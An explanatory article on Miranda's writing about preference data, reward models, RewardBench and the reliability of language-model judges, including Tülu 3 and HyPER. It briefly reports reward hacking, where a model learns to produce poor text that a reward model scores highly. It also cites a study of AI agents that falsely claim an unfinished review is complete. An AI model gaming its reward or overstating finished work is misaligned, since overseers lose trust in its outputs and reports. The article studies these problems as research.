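# Lester James V. Miranda's blog writing on preference data, reward models and language-model judges

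## Who Miranda is and how preference data trains a language model

Lester James V. Miranda, who goes by Lj, is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to analyse and produce human language. He studies the data used to develop language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. On his blog he writes about whether a person or another language model should label that data, and what a model can learn from records of which of two answers someone preferred. Developers call these records preference data and use them late in training to steer a model towards answers that people want.

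Miranda came to the subject through annotation software. According to the blog's "about" page, he worked in bioinformatics and consulting before becoming an engineer at Explosion, which makes spaCy, an open-source library for linguistic analysis, and Prodigy, a tool for labelling text. In *Reflections of a Pinoy applying to CS PhD programs abroad* (2025), he traces his interest in data-centric research, which tries to improve a system through its data more than its design, to his engineering work on Prodigy. He also built resources for Tagalog, including a dataset that marks the names of people, places and organisations. Although he writes about handing annotation to machines, he labelled this dataset by hand, in rounds, alongside two annotators he had hired. He told students in *Guest lecture @ DLSU Manila* (2024) that the team checked each batch and revised its guidelines before starting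 the next.

He left Explosion to become a predoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. There he worked on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two releases of open language models, and co-led HyPER, a method for deciding which comparisons should go to a human judge. He also co-led M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of reward models, with outside collaborators. In autumn 2025 he began a PhD at Cambridge's Language Technology Laboratory, where he works with Anna Korhonen. By May 2026, when he published *The Filipino qualities we need to build world-class language technologies*, he was exploring machine-written training data for languages with little human-written data.

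### What the blog can and cannot support

Some of Miranda's posts are weekend experiments, such as *Draw me a swordsman* (2025), in which he asked several language models to produce pixel art through a drawing program. Others are lectures written up afterwards, such as *Guest lecture @ UNC Charlotte* (2024), on labelling with language models. *Field Report* (2025) is a conference diary with short notes on papers he liked. He also posts essays on the state of Filipino NLP and announcements of his own papers.

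Miranda's blog experiments are usually small, and he says so. In *Labeling with GPT-3 using annotation guidelines* (2023), he used only 496 test samples to save money. On a sample of that size, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a gap of two or three points between two prompts could easily be noise. The models he tested in 2023 are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do on the same task. In *contrast pairs* (2024), a study of how far apart chosen and rejected responses lie, he calls the exercise "just a curiosity" and admits to doubts about how he prepared one dataset. Many of its responses had tied scores, and which of them counted as chosen depended on the sorting function in his code.

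The experiments in Miranda's papers are larger than those on his blog. For *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) compared ten language models as sources of training data in six languages. They generated the data three times with different random seeds, trained 240 smaller models on the results, and checked whether the ranking held when they swapped the underlying model. His papers also go through peer review. Miranda recounts that ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected HyPER, and that ACL, a leading NLP conference, accepted it after further work. His blog posts aren't peer reviewed, but he publishes the code for several of his experiments so that anyone can rerun them.

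A post is good evidence of what Miranda thought when he wrote it, and often of why he later studied a question seriously. Its general claims about how models behave need further checking, and where a paper addresses the same question, the paper is better evidence.

### Post-training in order

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Post-Training*, a textbook chapter hosted at Stanford, explains that the model is then trained further because being good at predicting words is not the same as being helpful or harmless. In *Desiderata for Filipino NLP in the Age of LLMs*, Miranda (2024) describes post-training as the stage that adapts a pretrained model to chat, so that it follows instructions and responds as people prefer. He divides it into instruction finetuning and preference finetuning.

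Instruction finetuning comes first. The model learns to reproduce good responses to instructions, some of which come with a passage of context. In 2024, Miranda thought instruction data were a better investment for Filipino than preference data, and hoped for 100,000 to 400,000 examples. A laboratory with a decent grant can finetune a seven-billion-parameter model on such data. He wrote that preference data take more annotation effort and require a model that already works in the language. There is little point in asking a Tagalog speaker to choose between two responses if neither is in passable Tagalog.

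Developers next collect preference pairs. A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The developers then usually discard the finer grades and label one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The method relies on people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert, a former colleague of Miranda's at Ai2, explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also warns that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, and that both responses may be wrong.

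The pairs work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, since each family of models phrases things differently. That makes old datasets hard to reuse, and new ones are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. According to him, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Many teams turn to synthetic feedback, in which a language model picks the better response.

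Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models that Miranda helped to write, reports that accuracy on two widely used sets of human preferences tops out between 60 and 70 per cent because the annotators disagreed with one another.

### From a pair to a score

A language model produces far more responses than anyone could label, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to stand in for the labellers. They copy the language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next word, with one that gives a single number. Miranda says the hope is that the reward model will capture the nuance and diversity of human judgment. He adds that preference is subjective and that few studies have tried to spell out what it consists of.

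To turn pairs into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(chosen) and r(rejected) for the two scores. Then

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

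loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, which is the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. The loss is about 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would imply a probability of only 0.27 for that choice, and the loss would be about 1.31. Training adjusts the gap between the scores in proportion to one minus the probability, so the adjustment is nearly three times as large in the second case, where the model ranked the responses wrongly.

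The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 0.73. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

The formula can partly account for disagreement. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer one response, the loss is smallest when its score is 1 higher than the other's. If they split evenly, the loss is smallest when the scores are equal. But the scores would also be equal if every labeller found the two responses interchangeable, so they don't distinguish opposed tastes from indifference. Often each pair has only one label, in which case the data contain no record of a split.

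The last step is to optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model imperfectly approximates human preferences, the language model can learn to produce poor text that scores highly. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits this. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

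Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. It divides a response's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the starting model, and uses the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant, in place of a reward score.

### How RewardBench scores a reward model

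Before 2024 there was no standard way to tell whether a reward model was any good, other than training a language model with it and looking at the outcome. Lambert and colleagues assembled prompts with two responses each, one of them better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. The reward model scores each response separately, and a win is counted when the better response gets the higher score. The final result is the share of wins, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so scores of 1.2 against 0.2 and 0.21 against 0.20 each count as one win.

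The pairs fall into five sections. The right-hand column gives the results of ArmoRM, the best open reward model in the original paper.

| Section | Pairs | What the pairs test | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Telling a thorough answer from a weak one | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and subtly off-topic answers | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones | 92.2 |
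| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics and code against faulty versions | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Agreement with older human preference data | 74.3 |

The overall score is the average of the section scores, with Prior Sets given half weight, partly because its data are noisy. ArmoRM's overall score is 89.0.

The Chat Hard results best show what flaws the test can detect. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, picked the right response in 91 per cent of one set of ordinary comparisons, but in only 31 per cent when the rejected response was a fluent answer to a slightly different question. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model had probably learned to reward responses that looked like good answers.

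The main sections consist of pairs with a defensible right answer, so a high score on them is evidence that a reward model can detect a bug or an evasion. It is much weaker evidence about pairs on which reasonable people differ. ArmoRM's lowest result, 74.3 on the older human data, is consistent with that.

Top scores have since moved closer together. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports about 93 for the leading models and 90.8 for ArmoRM, using an average that excludes Prior Sets. Some older results also need rechecking. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of one leading reward model removed 4,957 pairs from their training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

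Its direct successor is *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). It mostly sets one right response against three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Researchers in 2026 use it alongside other general tests, as in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), and specialised ones such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026).

Malik and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on pairs predicts how useful a reward model will be, a question the 2024 paper had left for later. It does for picking the best of 16 already generated responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The link is much weaker for reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those that scored from about 50 to 68 on the new benchmark produced language models of similar quality, provided the reward model suited the language model and its training prompts. A reward model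 built from a different model family than the language model often gave poor results, even when its benchmark score was among the highest.

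## Language models as annotators and judges

A language-model judge does work that a human annotator would otherwise do. Miranda describes that work most fully in *Some thoughts on the annotation process* (2023), which he wrote while his team was relabelling its Tagalog dataset of names. In each round every annotator labelled the same 800 to 1,000 texts, which took up to two weeks. Miranda then measured how far they agreed. One of his measures was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

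kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two annotators agree on 80 per cent of items and chance would give 50 per cent, their kappa is 0.6. Most words in a text are not part of a name, so they dominate a word-by-word count. Miranda therefore also compared annotators in pairs using F1, which is high only if one annotator marked most of the names the other marked and few others.

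The team met for up to an hour to discuss confusing cases and decide which rules to add, rewrite or keep. They then updated the guidelines and corrected earlier labels, though nobody checked those corrections. The process took six or seven rounds over four months. Miranda stopped at 7,000 texts because his budget was running low, even though the learning curve suggested that more data would still help.

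In this procedure, disagreement between annotators is a problem to fix. Miranda traces most of it to unusual cases and vague rules, and the solution is usually a better rule. This works well for labelling names, because if two people disagree over whether a presidential palace is a place or an organisation, the team can pick an answer and write it down.

### GPT-3 as an annotator

Miranda had tried using a model to annotate data a few months earlier. For *How can language models augment the annotation process?* (2023), he took sentences about the minimum wage from a published corpus, each labelled as a supporting argument, an opposing argument or no argument. He had GPT-3 label the test sentences using a short instruction with no examples (zero-shot prompting). For comparison, he trained a conventional classifier on about 1,800 labelled sentences.

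GPT-3 scored 81.45 and the classifier 79.88 on micro F1, which here is the percentage of correct labels. The gap is about eight of some 497 sentences, too few to show that GPT-3 was better. The scores do suggest that a short instruction could do about as well as a classifier that needed 1,800 labelled examples.

Miranda warns against concluding that GPT-3 could replace the classifier in a working product. He knew its score only because the corpus came with labels. Someone starting a new project has no such labels and can't tell which fifth or so of the model's answers are wrong. He therefore calls the model's answers "silver-standard" labels, a draft for a person to refine into the gold standard.

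He also tried two ways of helping the person doing the refining. In one, GPT-3 highlighted the claim and the premise in each sentence and left the reasoning to him. In the other, it proposed a label and explained it. The explanations helped with sentences that were hard to parse. But the more the model supplied, the less attentive he became, because accepting its suggestion was easier than thinking the sentence through. He worried that a fluent explanation of a wrong label would make this worse.

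Miranda was more positive by February 2024, when he said in his lecture at UNC Charlotte that he had worked faster and more accurately when correcting a model's labels than when labeling from scratch. He gives no timings or error counts in the lecture or in the 2023 post, where he says his remarks on efficiency come from personal experience. The two accounts are compatible, but an annotator who has stopped checking the labels will also be fast, and about as accurate as the model. That is an improvement only if the model was more accurate than the annotator. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that common ways of adding a person lead experts to rubber-stamp the model's suggestions. Dietz proposes that people decide what information matters and the model looks for it in large numbers of outputs.

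### Annotation guidelines as prompts

Guidelines help people label consistently, so they might help a model too. Miranda tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, which could handle only 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including its answer. Most guidelines were too long, so he cut them into chunks. The model answered after reading the first chunk, then received each further chunk along with its previous answer, which it could revise.

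The prompt with the guidelines written for this corpus scored 61.90, while the short prompt scored 81.45. Answering "no argument" every time would have scored about 54. Miranda reports this as a negative result but cautions that one prompt may have been written worse than the other, and that a later chunk may have overturned a correct answer from the first. In the lecture, he guesses that prompts have a "dialect" of their own, so text written for people doesn't work well in them.

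He also tried guidelines from two other papers on the simpler question of whether a sentence is an argument. The model scored 68.35 with the corpus's own guidelines, and 60.08 and 42.54 with the other two, where it labeled far too many sentences as no argument. Some of those labels may not be the model's mistakes, because the papers define an argument differently. In the lecture he suggests testing draft guidelines on a model as a first pass, alongside the usual pilot with a few people.

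Newer models can take in a whole set of guidelines at once. Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the instructions that Swedish annotators had used for three tasks, and compared the labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but allows for more than two annotators.

| Task | People only | People and Claude | People and GPT-4o | The two models only |
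|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts of arguments in editorials | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Marking argumentative passages in forum threads | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Marking what a political tweet is for or against | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Agreement stayed about the same when Claude was added to the group, so by this measure Claude was comparable to another human annotator. The same was true of GPT-4o only on the forum threads. This is a low standard, since the people barely agreed about the editorials. The models also returned around 100 of the 500 tweets in the wrong format or without labels. Lindahl didn't try a short prompt, so the figures don't show whether the guidelines helped. But they are evidence against the idea that a model can't use instructions written for people, and they make the chunking a more likely explanation for Miranda's result.

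### The case for a human step

Miranda ended the lecture with his most general advice on models as annotators, which is to ask what the label is supposed to reflect before starting a project. He borrows two terms from a 2022 paper by Röttger and colleagues. In prescriptive annotation, each item has a correct answer, as when marking names or parts of speech. Descriptive annotation aims to capture the range of human judgment, as when labeling hate speech or collecting human preferences. He considers language models "pretty good" at prescriptive work. But a model is only as good as its prompt, and prompts leave a lot of room for ambiguity, so he advises having humans annotate after the model rather than using its labels as they are.

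Miranda's argument depends less on the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation than it seems to. He bases the need for the human step on the ambiguity of prompts, which affects the labelling of names as much as the labelling of preferences. He praises models for prescriptive annotation and classes preferences as descriptive, but he never says that models are bad at descriptive annotation and leaves his audience to infer it.

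His claim about prescriptive work also needs the condition that the judge can do the task itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,200 model responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning as correct or incorrect, then showed language-model judges pairs with one of each. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer itself and 0.30 on questions it got wrong. Giving it an expert's answer to consult raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.83, while giving it its own wrong answer lowered the second to 0.16. Even though every item had a correct label, the judge was unreliable on questions it couldn't answer without an expert's answer. Today's models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o could, so the condition will hold more often.

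In the same experiment, Krumdick and colleagues had judges grade single responses with different reference answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's answer, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified, and 0.46 with no reference answer. This suggests that a person can check one answer per question and leave the model to grade every response against it, which would take less work than correcting the labels one by one, as Miranda did.

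Descriptive annotation needs more than one person correcting the model's label. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer response A to response B. A judge that picks A agrees with 60 of them, the most any single label can match. A reward model trained on all 100 human labels would score A about 0.4 higher than B. If it is trained only on the judge's label, its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data sets no limit on the gap. A reviewer's approval of the label doesn't change this. To record the split, several people would have to label the pair independently, preferably before seeing the model's suggestion.

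Not all preferences are descriptive, either. In many pairs one response contains a bug or a false statement, and anyone who notices will choose the other. Miranda's classification fits these pairs much less well than pairs that differ in tone or values. In the lecture he also praised CoAnnotating, which uses a measure of uncertainty to divide items between people and a chat model. He later worked on HyPER, which divides preference pairs in a similar way.

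### Giving the judge tools

In Miranda's own experiments, a model labels one sentence at a time, whereas judges compare two responses. His argument about the reliability of judges therefore rests mainly on evidence from annotation. He wrote briefly about judges again in August 2025, in his diary of the ACL conference. At Ai2, he had been finetuning models to use tools, and he highlighted a paper on giving tools to judges, saying there was "good empirical evidence" for using them during annotation.

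*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model first decides whether the responses contain facts, code or mathematics worth checking. If so, the system searches the web or runs code, then uses the results to pick the better response. If no tool fits, an ordinary language-model judge decides.

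The gain was largest for code. On hard programming problems, a judge given one widely used prompt picked the correct solution 38 per cent of the time without tools, which is worse than guessing, and 72 per cent with them. GPT-4 had written the faulty solutions, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that judges favour text resembling their own.

On long factual answers, tools raised GPT-4o's score from 63 to 81 per cent when the prompt only asked for the better text. A longer prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78 per cent without tools, and adding them raised that by only two points. On mathematics, the longer prompt without tools beat every version with tools on one dataset but did worse than the tools on another. On easy programming problems, where judges were already nearly perfect, the tools lowered scores by up to nine points.

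Miranda's phrase is fair for code. For facts, a better prompt could achieve most of the improvement, which supports his point in the lecture about how much depends on prompting. Findeis and colleagues mainly tested pairs on which experts agree, and they point out that a judge's goal is less clear for other pairs. A judge can use a search engine to check a date, but not to find out which of two polite refusals people would prefer.

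### Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

In his 2023 posts, Miranda compares a model's labels with a person's, but he doesn't report what happens when the model labels the same item again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common one for that task. The figure was about 5 per cent or less for half the tasks, but over 20 per cent for more than a quarter of them.

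Several design choices raised the average. Yagubyan picked pairs of similar quality, shuffled the order of the responses between runs, and left the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, at its default of 1. At temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next token, the rates fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

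Some variation remains even when the settings are identical. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four larger judges ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 per cent. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7 per cent. The likely cause is that cloud providers process many requests together, which can create tiny rounding differences that tip a close choice between words. Ayyagari didn't test this explanation.

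Such changes barely affect a ranking of models and matter much more for individual labels. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard, and ran the same set-up three times on one day. The overall score moved by about one point. Yet between any two runs, an average of 21.2 per cent of prompts changed from a win, a tie or a loss to something else. In the first two runs 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. (Yorke counts differences between two runs and Yagubyan counts departures from the majority, so their percentages aren't comparable.)

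Most of the instability occurs when the judge rates two answers as nearly equal. When Yorke's judge had rated them as exactly equal, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent when it had a strong preference. This limits the harm to a reward model, because if the labels on near-equal responses are random, then over many such pairs the model learns to give those responses similar scores, which is roughly correct. But these random splits don't show whether people disagree, so rerunning a judge can't replace asking several people.

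Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning made it much more consistent. Only 2 to 7 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the set-up. With the original judging criteria, however, the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent, so a developer who discards ties would have lost nearly half the data.

Clearly defined categories may help more. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents that had left a review unfinished, by whether each report admitted the gap, omitted it or falsely claimed that the review was complete. Eight identical runs gave the same verdict on 91.1 per cent of the reports. This is prescriptive annotation with a much newer judge, and either difference could explain the better result.

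Repeating a judgment and taking the majority reduces random changes. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average to match the 50-run majority 95 per cent of the time. Repetition doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time, or one that several judges share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three judges with three human annotators on analyses of human rights cases. The judges agreed with one another on how comprehensive the analyses were at an alpha of 0.41, compared with only 0.09 for the annotators. But each judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. The judges apparently shared a standard that differed from the annotators', though part of the weak correlation may come from the annotators' disagreement with one another.

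## Human and synthetic preference data

In his March 2024 post on contrast pairs, written before he co-led HyPER, Miranda measured how much the chosen and rejected responses differ in several public preference datasets. He was interested in synthetic data, and thought it might be easier to generate two responses a set distance apart than two with a set difference in quality.

### Measuring the distance between two responses

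Miranda ran each response through a small model that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. If v_c and v_r are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, the cosine distance between them is

d = 1 − (v_c · v_r) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_r‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

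Miranda compared five datasets. AlpacaFarm had the most similar pairs and Nectar the least similar. Nectar has seven ranked responses to each prompt, most of them written by different models, and he paired the best with the worst, so large distances are to be expected. Pairs of summaries from an OpenAI dataset were fairly close, since two summaries of one text have to cover the same material. In the pairs he read, he noticed that the rejected summary had often left something out.

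He then checked whether lower-ranked responses were also further from the top-ranked one. Two of the datasets record only comparisons between pairs of responses, so he ordered the responses using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results.

| Dataset | Average number of ranks | Correlation of distance with rank | Correlation of distance with Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 4.1 | 0.779 | −0.534 |
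| Stanford Human Preferences (simple explanations) | 4.6 | 0.785 | −0.458 |
| Nectar | 7 | 0.818 | not calculated |

The lower a response ranked, the less it resembled the winner. Distance accounts for 61 to 67 per cent of the variation in rank but only 21 to 29 per cent of the variation in Elo rating (these figures are the squared correlations). The correlations with Elo are negative because a higher rating is better. Ratings reflect how much better one response is than another, which a developer would want to control when generating pairs. Miranda concludes that distance correlates with human judgment, but the highest correlation comes from Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the responses.

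The distance between two responses' embeddings doesn't show which response is better, because it is the same in either order. A developer who generated a pair 0.3 apart would still need a judge to choose between them. A small distance also doesn't mean a small difference in quality. Two answers that differ only in a date may have almost the same embedding even though one is wrong, and two equally good answers in different styles may be far apart. Miranda calls the distance "lexical", but embeddings capture meaning as well as wording, so a large distance could reflect different words or different claims.

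He also found that the distances in HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, looked much the same whichever quality he used to pick the winner. He trusts this result least because of the tied scores. Python's sort leaves tied responses in their original order, so he may often have measured the same pair for several qualities, which alone would make the results look alike.

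### The Tülu 3 pipeline

Miranda later helped generate preference pairs on a much larger scale for Tülu 3. He describes his main contribution as "scaling-up our preference data using a synthetic on-policy pipeline", where "on-policy" means that some of the responses come from the model being trained. The Tülu 3 paper credits seven people, including Miranda, with the preference-tuned models.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) adapted the pipeline from an earlier dataset, UltraFeedback. They began with prompts, some already used for instruction finetuning and some new. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones to write responses. For some prompts, they paired a response from the Tülu model with one from another model. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.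 The team used the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

Suppose the four responses have average ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. The first is the chosen response and any of the other three may be the rejected one, but the pair doesn't include the gap between their ratings, which could be as small as 0.5 points or as large as 1.5. If Miranda's correlation holds for these data, lower-rated responses also tend to differ more from the chosen one, so picking the rejected response at random gives the model a mix of similar and dissimilar pairs.

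The final collection has 354,192 pairs, none of them labelled by people. The team trained its language models on these pairs with length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. This is meant to counter the tendency of both people and language-model judges to prefer longer answers.

The table shows scores before and after this stage for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

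| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

The largest gain is on AlpacaEval, where a language model also picks the winner. Training on GPT-4o's preferences may help there partly because the two models tend to choose similar answers. The gains in mathematics are more convincing, since those answers are either right or wrong. Safety and coding scores fell. The average also rose on tests that the team had set aside and not used to guide development, from 29.9 to 31.9 for the smaller model and from 41.0 to 44.4 for the larger one.

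These figures show the value of the whole preference stage, and smaller experiments suggest what made the data work. Including responses from the model being trained gave better results than using only other models' responses. More distinct prompts also helped, but making extra pairs from the same prompts didn't. The average score barely changed when the team expanded UltraFeedback this way from 64,000 pairs to 383,000.

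The choice of judge made little difference. Five language models labelled the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. The training settings mattered far more. On UltraFeedback alone, length-normalised DPO averaged between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on the learning rate, the constant in the DPO score and the number of passes through the data. A gap of a point or two between two preference datasets could therefore come from settings that happen to suit one of them. The five judges may also share biases, so their similar results don't show that a judge is as good as a person.

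### Pairs that need no judge

The method used to make some of the Tülu 3 pairs determined which response was preferred. Lambert and colleagues started with prompts that contained constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, and responses that met them. GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint. A response to the rewritten prompt breaks the original instructions, so it became the rejected response. This is close to Miranda's idea of generating pairs to a specification, except that the specification also determines which response is better. Adding nearly 20,000 such pairs clearly improved the IFEval score and hardly lowered the overall average. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that labeling takes no extra work when code can check the constraint.

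Similar sets of synthetic pairs for mathematics and code didn't improve the scores they were meant to, and the team left them out.

For mathematics and precise instructions, Tülu 3's last training stage replaces preferences with a reward that the model earns only when a program confirms its answer is correct. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on MATH during preference training, then rose to 67.3 in this stage. Where a program can check the answer, there may be little reason to collect preferences from people or language-model judges.

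### HyPER

The Tülu 3 team also tested its pipeline on existing datasets, including MultiPref, which Miranda and his co-authors had built for HyPER. The team kept the prompts but generated new responses and labels, and the regenerated datasets produced better models than the originals.

The team replaced the responses along with the labels, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better labeller than people. UltraFeedback improved too, though its original labels had already come from a language model. Its gain must have come from the newer responses or the newer judge, and the same could be true of MultiPref.

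HyPER is a better test of the labels themselves because people and a language model labelled the same pairs, so the researchers could swap one label for the other without changing the responses. Miranda's summary in his conference diary is that people are better than language models at annotating some pairs, and that a router can use this to decide whether a person or a model should label each pair.

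One way of dividing preference pairs between human annotators and a language model is better than another if the resulting labels train a better reward model. There are 2^n ways to divide n pairs, so a hundred pairs allow about 10^30 divisions, far too many to train a reward model on each. Miranda and his co-authors instead trained reward models on a sample of divisions, then fitted a second model to predict a reward model's score from the kinds of pairs that went to people. They could then search for a division with a high predicted score without training a reward model on each one.

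HyPER's predictor is fitted to the effect of the labels on the reward model, which is closer to what a developer cares about than the judge's uncertainty. Sending people the pairs on which the judge is least certain would miss any pairs it labels confidently but wrongly, where a human label would help. It could also include pairs whose responses are equally good, where a human label adds little.

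In *Lecture 7*, Lambert cites HyPER and another 2025 paper to support the conclusion that the best mix is for people to label hard pairs and a language model to label most pairs. He contrasts this with earlier work that claimed AI feedback could replace human labels entirely, especially for chat. The later papers used broader tests that included reasoning.

The result depends on the test used to score the reward models. If that test is RewardBench, where most pairs have a defensible right answer, the router learns which pairs people should label to help a reward model detect a bug or an evasion. It isn't trained to send people the pairs they would disagree about. HyPER's standard for a better label is therefore closer to prescriptive than descriptive annotation, even though Miranda classes preferences as descriptive.

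A division of labour that gives the highest benchmark score may not give the best chatbot, because reward-model accuracy is only, in Lambert's words, "a proxy for a proxy".

A stronger judge will correctly label some pairs that needed a person in 2024, but it may also make new kinds of mistakes. Someone would then have to refit the router on pairs that both people and the new judge have labelled. All of those pairs need human labels, even the ones the router would have sent to the judge, so HyPER saves money only if the refitted router also works on a much larger set of new pairs.

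### The price and supply of human labels

Lambert estimates that a human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, human labels for the 271,409 pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 would cost between about $270,000 and $2.7 million, and a model's labels would cost less than $2,800. Having people label a fifth of the pairs would cost between $54,000 and $540,000, so human labels would account for almost all of the cost of a hybrid dataset.

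The difference grows each time a team retrains, since a new model may need new pairs. A developer can rerun a synthetic pipeline in days, but new human data requires another contract. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that buyers have to discard a larger share of the early batches, and that millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a final model. Default contract terms also often forbid buyers from publishing the data, which helps explain why so little of it is open.

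The main open exception is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. However, Lambert and colleagues left HelpSteer2 out of Tülu 3's final data because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared without agreeing to their use in training. An academic team that wants human preference data may be unable to afford new data or to use existing data safely.

The case for paying for human labels anyway is that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise and more bias. Suppose one kind of response is always better, but annotators carelessly pick the wrong one 30 per cent of the time. With enough pairs, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula still learns to score the better kind about 0.85 higher.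 If a judge instead prefers longer answers regardless of content, the reward model will learn that preference too, and more of the judge's labels won't correct it.

However, the rule is too favourable to human annotators. Lambert also warns that human preference data can favour long answers, flattery and responses with an appealing opening. Some of what the rule counts as noise may be real disagreement between annotators, a question Lambert leaves open.

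Agreement rates can't show how biased a judge is. For one of its tests of instruction-following, the Tülu 3 team built an automatic evaluation that agreed with human judgments 69.4 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (67 per cent). A judge could agree with people that often and still make most of its errors in the same direction.

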